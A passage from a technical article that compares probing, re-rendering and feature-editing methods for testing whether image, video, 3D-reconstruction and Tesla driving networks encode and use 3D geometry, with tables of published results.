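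| Model | Depth | Orientation | Matches, small change | Matches, large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 68.8 | 47.6 | 90.6 | 32.0 |
| DeiT III (classifies images) | 59.7 | 26.9 | 91.5 | 22.0 |
| MiDaS | 58.5 | 39.9 | 82.2 | 22.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 51.9 | 40.3 | 91.2 | 11.1 |
| MAE | 36.3 | 30.3 | 76.9 | 11.1 |
| CLIP | 25.0 | 17.0 | 42.3 | 10.7 |

Stable Diffusion and MiDaS were almost equally good at surface orientation, but MiDaS found twice as many correct matches after a large change of viewpoint. DeiT III also matched much better than Stable Diffusion, despite being much worse at orientation. Across all the models in the study, depth and orientation scores correlated strongly with each other (above 0.82), but much less with matching scores across large viewpoint changes.

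After a large change of viewpoint, Stable Diffusion tended to confuse one chair leg with another, or one corner of the seat with another. Its features apparently record what a part is and roughly where it appears in the image, but not which of several similar parts it is.

Probes, like decoders, can benefit from guessing. CLIP's depth score was 52 per cent for photographs of rooms, about double its score for objects. El Banani and colleagues think its features mostly capture rules of thumb, such as "floor pixels are close". These rules help much less with objects, which appear in many positions.

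### 3D structure in video generators

Videos show the same scene from many positions, so models trained on them might learn its geometry without any 3D data. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang and colleagues tested this by taking frozen features for four frames of a video and training a shallow transformer to use them to predict the depth at each pixel, the camera poses, and the 3D position of each visible point in the first frame's coordinate system.

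They included two models for comparison. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the probe has to work out any relation between frames by itself. Fast3R learned from 3D data to predict the same kind of 3D points. These are the results for DL3DV:

| Features | What the model learned to do | Point error | Depth error | Pose score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-14B | generate video | 1.05 | 0.323 | 66.0 |
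| Open-Sora 2.0 | generate video | 1.31 | 0.445 | 60.7 |
| Fast3R | predict 3D points | 1.38 | 0.514 | 63.7 |
| V-JEPA | describe video, without labels | 1.58 | 0.613 | 55.8 |
| CogVideoX | generate video | 1.75 | 0.608 | 48.6 |
| DINOv2 | describe images, without labels | 2.81 | 0.534 | 24.5 |

WAN2.1-14B, which was trained only to generate videos, beat Fast3R on all three measures. Fast3R was slightly better on CO3Dv2, a set of videos of single objects, but it had been trained on that dataset and not on DL3DV. WAN2.1-14B still had the lowest errors of the four models tested when the probe was half as wide.

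DINOv2 had a lower depth error than V-JEPA and CogVideoX but by far the highest point error. It seems to encode the depth within each frame fairly well but not how the frames fit together.

The same study then compared the probe's point errors with direct feature matching on CO3Dv2. DINOv2 was particularly good at matching points between views, even though the probe predicted 3D points poorly from its features. The video generators were worse at matching than other models with similar point errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the generators match less well because researchers add noise to a video before extracting their features, and because some features may describe motion, which can differ between frames even at the same point.

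In re-rendering tests that splat features directly, the blobs average out features that disagree between views. Such a test would probably give a blurry picture for a video generator even when a probe can read the scene's geometry accurately. The results also qualify El Banani and colleagues' use of matching as a measure of 3D awareness, because good matching is neither necessary nor sufficient for a probe to recover a scene's layout.

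### When a rendering and a probe disagree

If a model renders badly but a probe reads its geometry well, the probe's result should usually count for more. It shows that the information is recoverable, provided that suitable controls rule out guesses and the flat image cues that Ding tested for. A failed rendering doesn't refute that, but it may show that the features lack something else.

Stable Diffusion came last in Feat2GS on DTU, yet El Banani and colleagues found that its features encode surface orientation better than most. Feat2GS needs features that stay similar across several photographs, while an orientation probe uses only one. Stable Diffusion's low rendering score therefore probably reflects poor consistency between views rather than missing information about shape.

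CLIP shows the opposite disagreement. In Feat2GS it beat DINOv2 on DTU in both picture quality and point accuracy, but it did far worse than DINOv2 in El Banani and colleagues' depth test. This is probably because a readout fitted to one scene only needs features that differ between places in that scene, whereas a depth probe has to learn a rule that also works on new photographs. CLIP's success in Feat2GS is therefore poor evidence that its features encode depth.

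Researchers can learn more from a failed rendering by running the same test on features that definitely contain the geometry, such as measured depth combined with colour. If those features also render poorly, the fault lies in the decoder, the cameras or the score. If they render well, the low score reflects something about the model's features, though they may still hold the geometry in a form this decoder can't use.

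### What each test costs in labelled data

Rendering tests need only photographs, as mentioned earlier, but the requirements of direct probes vary widely:

| Test | Data for fitting | Data for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Feat2GS | two to seven photographs of each scene, with DUSt3R's cameras and points | other photographs of the scene |
| Depth probe for rooms (El Banani and colleagues) | 24,231 images with measured depth | images with measured depth |
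| Matching in rooms (El Banani and colleagues) | none | 1,500 image pairs with depth and camera poses |
| Video probe (Huang and colleagues) | about 15,000 videos with geometry estimated by VGGT | further videos with VGGT's estimates |

Matching takes the least effort of the direct tests and is a sensible first check when a rendering looks bad. It needs no decoder or training, so it avoids most of the causes of failure described above, but it can't detect depth that a model encodes differently in each view.

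Huang and colleagues used VGGT to label the geometry in every video instead of measuring it. VGGT received all the frames while the probe received only four, so its labels should be considerably more accurate than anything the probe could infer. Kaashyap and colleagues similarly took their point matches from an existing network, RoMa v2. Labels from a network make direct probes almost as easy to run as rendering tests, but they also reward a probe for reproducing that network's mistakes, which a held-out photograph does not.

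## Does the model use the structure that a rendering reveals?

Rendering tests and direct probes show what an added network can read from a model's features, but not whether the model itself uses that information. A model might encode that a chair is two metres away only because distance correlates with something else it uses, and its output might never depend on the distance.

Researchers can test for use by changing the features and watching the output. Suppose a linear probe reads a distance p from a feature vector z as p = w · z. To make the probe read a different distance p*, they add a multiple of w:

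z′ = z + ((p* − p) / ‖w‖²) w

They then replace z with z′ and run the model's remaining layers. If an image generator uses the distance that the probe reads, changing that distance from two metres to three should make the chair a third smaller in the picture.

### What an edit can get wrong

A model might store distance twice, so that z = (2, 2) for a chair two metres away. Suppose the probe reads the first number, but the rest of the model uses the second. Editing z so that the probe reads three metres gives z′ = (3, 2), and the output stays the same. The edit changed only the copy that the rest of the model doesn't use, so the unchanged output doesn't show that the model ignores distance. This may be why Ding's edit of PixArt-α left the viewpoint unchanged.

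No photograph would produce the vector (3, 2), since the two numbers normally agree. The later layers were never trained on such a combination, so a change in the output may only mean that they are malfunctioning. A smeared or broken chair would show that the features affect the output, but not that they represent distance.

Edits can also have side effects. If the distant chairs in the probe's training images were usually darker, w may partly encode brightness, and the edit will then darken the chair as well as move it.

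Researchers can guard against these problems by predicting a specific change, starting with small edits, and comparing them with edits of the same size in random directions. Almost any large edit makes a picture worse, but a chair that shrinks by a third and keeps its colour is much harder to explain unless the model uses distance. The arithmetic with Generative Query Network scenes was a test of this type, but that model had learned to draw new views.

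### Moving objects inside an image generator

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for a representation of depth inside Stable Diffusion v1, an image generator trained without any depth data. They generated 1,000 images, each in 15 denoising steps, and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones, such as corrupted images and flat comic art. They used one network, MiDaS, to estimate the depth in each finished image and another, TRACER, to mark the main foreground object.

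They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the generator's features at each step. Foreground overlap is twice the area shared by the predicted and marked objects, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. Lower depth error is better.

| Features | Step | Foreground overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoising network | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
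| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights (best result) | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The probes could outline the foreground object by the second step and the layout of a hotel room by the fifth, when the decoded image still looked mostly like noise. MiDaS couldn't estimate the room's depth from the decoded images until step 11. The denoising network therefore seems to settle the layout before the decoded image shows it clearly.

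To test whether the generator uses this layout, the researchers shifted the outline of the foreground object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically in images 512 pixels wide. During the first five steps, they adjusted the features until the probe predicted the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. Across five edits for each of 371 test images, the object in the new picture had a median overlap of 0.69 with the target outline, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. Shifting the depth map similarly reduced the median error relative to the target from 1.02 to 0.63.

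This is good evidence that the generator uses these features, because the researchers chose the shifts at random and a malfunctioning network would be unlikely to put the object in the right place. It is weaker evidence about 3D structure, because both edits move something across the image, and a generator that had only a 2D layout could respond correctly.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers did change distance by inserting a second object into the depth map and gradually moving it further away. The generator drew the new object, which looked more distant as its depth increased and in one case became smaller. But the researchers had shrunk the object in the depth map to obey perspective, so its smaller size isn't independent evidence. They also edited the depth maps by hand and reported no scores. A stricter test would change only the depth and check whether the generator shrinks the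 object by the right amount.

Ding's later experiment with PixArt-α was closer to a re-rendering test because it concerned the camera, but the edit failed. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a generator has to place some objects in front of others in almost every picture but doesn't need to store the viewing direction as a single quantity. Evidence that a model uses one kind of spatial information therefore doesn't show that it uses another.

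### Geometry layer by layer

Networks such as DUSt3R and VGGT learn to output geometry, so they must compute it somewhere. In *Understanding Multi-View Transformers*, Gaubil, Starý and colleagues (2025) decoded a 3D reconstruction after every layer of DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 to study where this happens.

In these models, an encoder first processes each photograph separately. Later layers exchange information within each photograph through single-view attention and between photographs through cross-view attention. The researchers trained small probes to turn the features of each image patch into 3D points in the first camera's coordinate system. Each probe received only one patch at a time, so the probe itself couldn't compute how the photographs fit together.

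DUSt3R's encoder already provided a good reconstruction of the first photograph. The points from the second photograph started in the wrong place and moved into position over several layers. For the easiest fifth of image pairs, the share of these points close to their final position rose from 5 to nearly 50 per cent after the first block of layers. For the hardest fifth, the share after that block was less than half as high. VGGT's error barely changed at first and then fell abruptly.

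In all three models, cross-view attention accounted for about 70 per cent of the improvement in how well the two photographs' points agreed. Single-view attention accounted for most of the improvement in the shape that the second photograph's points formed on their own.

To test whether DUSt3R depends on these operations, the researchers disturbed one attention layer at a time. They mixed its attention weights with uniform weights, which made it less able to select useful patches. The table shows how much this increased the disagreement between the two photographs' points, in per cent:

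| Share of uniform weights | Cross-view, average layer | Single-view, average layer | Cross-view, worst layer | Single-view, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 | 0.4 | 28.1 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 31.2 | 6.5 | 227.2 | 35.4 |
| 100% | 448.4 | 68.3 | 3,497.7 | 264.0 |

The first row is the most convincing, because a 5 per cent change should keep the features close to their normal range. DUSt3R clearly relies on selecting information from the other photograph. But the researchers disturbed the attention weights, not the features along the directions that the probes read, so the experiment doesn't establish that later layers use the decoded 3D points.

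Their results for MLP layers, which process each patch separately, show why this matters. These layers made the decoded reconstructions worse on average, but when the researchers trained a smaller VGGT-style model without them, its error was 14.6 per cent higher. The layers may have done something useful that the probes missed, or they may only have added capacity. The second explanation has some support, because a larger model without MLP layers, with about as many weights as the original, had 5.6 per cent less error.

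### Switching off the matching heads

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, looked in the same three models for a quantity that none of them had learned to output. If a point in the scene appears at x₁ in one photograph and x₂ in another (pixel coordinates with a 1 added at the end), then

x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

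F is the fundamental matrix, a 3-by-3 matrix that depends only on the two cameras. For each point in one photograph, it gives the line in the other photograph where the matching point must lie.

Small probes recovered F well from VGGT and Depth Anything 3 from about layers 12 to 14 onwards, and from the early decoder layers of DUSt3R. In VGGT, shortly before this point, some attention heads had begun to link patches that show the same place. (Attention heads are separate attention operations that run in parallel within a layer.)

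The researchers then switched off the heads that were best at matching and calculated F from the camera poses each model produced. In VGGT, switching off just four heads in one layer caused substantial errors, while disturbing random early or late layers made little difference. This is better evidence that the models use the structure than a probe alone, because their own pose estimates got worse and the comparison with other layers shows that the damage was specific.

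The experiment also shows the risk of large edits. Switching off whole heads in DUSt3R, or all of a head's links to the other photograph, produced invalid camera poses in 72 per cent of cases. Removing only the links between matching patches did less damage but followed the same pattern. Bratulić and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may also have other functions that contribute to the effect.

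Gaubil and colleagues tried the opposite edit, replacing the attention weights of DUSt3R's matching heads with the true matches. The results barely changed when they edited the heads for one photograph and got slightly worse when they edited the heads for both, although perfect matches should have helped if finding matches were all these heads did. The later layers may be adapted to the heads' usual, less precise weights. The researchers also counted any head with more than 2 per cent accuracy as a matching head, so many of the heads they replaced probably had other functions.

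A model that uses geometry can still guess at parts of a scene that are hidden. When Bratulić and colleagues covered patches in one of two photographs, about half of the VGGT heads that had matched those patches still attended to the correct location, and the error in F rose only slightly. Since the patches were hidden, VGGT must have inferred these matches from the surroundings. Guesses in a re-rendering test can therefore come from the model's features as well as from the *decoder prior*.

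### Tesla's reconstructions and the steering command

Reconstruction networks have to use geometry because they output it. A driving network outputs steering and acceleration commands, so a 3D scene decoded from it is a by-product. Tesla's self-driving software uses such a network, which takes in camera video, navigation data and the car's speed.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described ways to inspect the network in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). Engineers can prompt "the same model" to predict 3D occupancy (which parts of the surrounding space are filled), traffic signs, and road boundaries. The model can also produce Gaussian blobs that engineers can view from any side. Elluswamy wrote in an accompanying post that a reconstruction takes about 220 milliseconds, while conventional Gaussian splatting can take up to tens of minutes. The post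 is translated in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025).

The post says only that Tesla *can* train the reconstruction together with the driving model, but in a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy describes the reconstruction as "part of the same neural network that produces the control action". So by Tesla's account, the reconstructions come from the driving network. Tesla's world simulator, which generates realistic driving videos, is a separate network, so its videos aren't evidence about what the driving network encodes.

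Elluswamy also explains that engineers can attach such outputs during training and detach them when the car drives. If the car can drive without producing the blobs, its steering can't depend on them, though it may still depend on the features the network uses to compute them.

Other driving systems connect their outputs differently. According to *Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving* (2025), UniAD and VAD process the scene through a series of decoders for tasks such as tracking objects and mapping the road, and the results of some modules feed into later ones. PARA-Drive instead runs its decoders in parallel on shared features. A mistake in the map can reach the driving plan directly when the decoders run in series, but when they run in parallel, either the map or the plan can be wrong while the other is right.

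### Why shared features aren't enough

Let z be the shared features, R the part that produces the reconstruction and A the part that produces the driving command. In a simple form of joint training, the network minimises

L = L_drive(A(z)) + λ L_scene(R(z))

where λ sets how much the reconstruction counts. Errors in the reconstruction change R and the encoder that computes z. They don't directly change A, because A plays no part in the reconstruction. Only driving errors determine which features A learns to use.

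Suppose that in the training videos, drivers nearly always brake when the brake lights of the car ahead come on. A could learn to respond to the lights and ignore the distance, while R learns to put the car ahead in exactly the right place. If the network then approached a stopped car with broken brake lights, the reconstruction would be correct, but the network might not brake.

Tesla is aware of this general problem. Elluswamy estimates that the network has to reduce about two billion input tokens to two outputs, which gives it many opportunities to learn false connections. In a June 2026 talk with the same title as the February one, he gives the example of the car braking because tree branches are shaking.

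Elluswamy argues that learning to reconstruct the scene helps the network learn the right connections. This is plausible, since joint training makes distances easier for A to use. SNAP's features similarly helped a simulated robot arm cope with camera shifts. But A may not use distances even when they are available.

Sharing features between R and A makes some of R's errors more informative. If R normally draws pedestrians reliably but misses one, the shared features may not contain that pedestrian, and A probably can't react to it. The same omission by a separate reconstruction model would reveal little about the driving network. This reasoning only works if A has no other route to the camera images, for example through earlier layers. It is also harder to infer that A uses what R draws, because a pedestrian in the reconstruction may have no effect on A.

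A convincing picture is even weaker evidence if the decoder is generative. Version 15 of Tesla's software shows drivers a generated video of their surroundings, called Reality View. According to *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (Seyfferth, 2026), a model with one billion parameters produces the video. Even if that model works from the driving network's features, it could fill gaps with plausible details that had no influence on the car's decision.

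### Testing what the car responds to

In the June talk, Elluswamy suggests using the reconstruction to find the cause of a mistake. If a car parks too close to a white car, engineers can check whether the network got the geometry wrong. That explanation would be plausible if the reconstruction puts the white car too far away. If the reconstruction is correct, the fault more likely lies in how A used the features.

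Engineers could test either explanation by changing the shared features until the reconstruction shows the white car half a metre closer, then checking whether the planned path moves away from it. They could also make edits of the same size in random directions to check whether any disturbance would have this effect. Elluswamy's 2025 talk includes no such experiment.

Tesla's simulator can change the driving network's input by altering a recorded scene so that another vehicle cuts across the car's path. Engineers can then see how the network responds. If the car brakes, the network's command must depend on something about the other vehicle. That could be the vehicle's 3D position, but it could also be its size in the image or its brake lights. To test whether position matters on its own, engineers could keep the brake lights off and change the vehicle's distance in the simulator, scaling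 the vehicle so that it stays the same size in the image.
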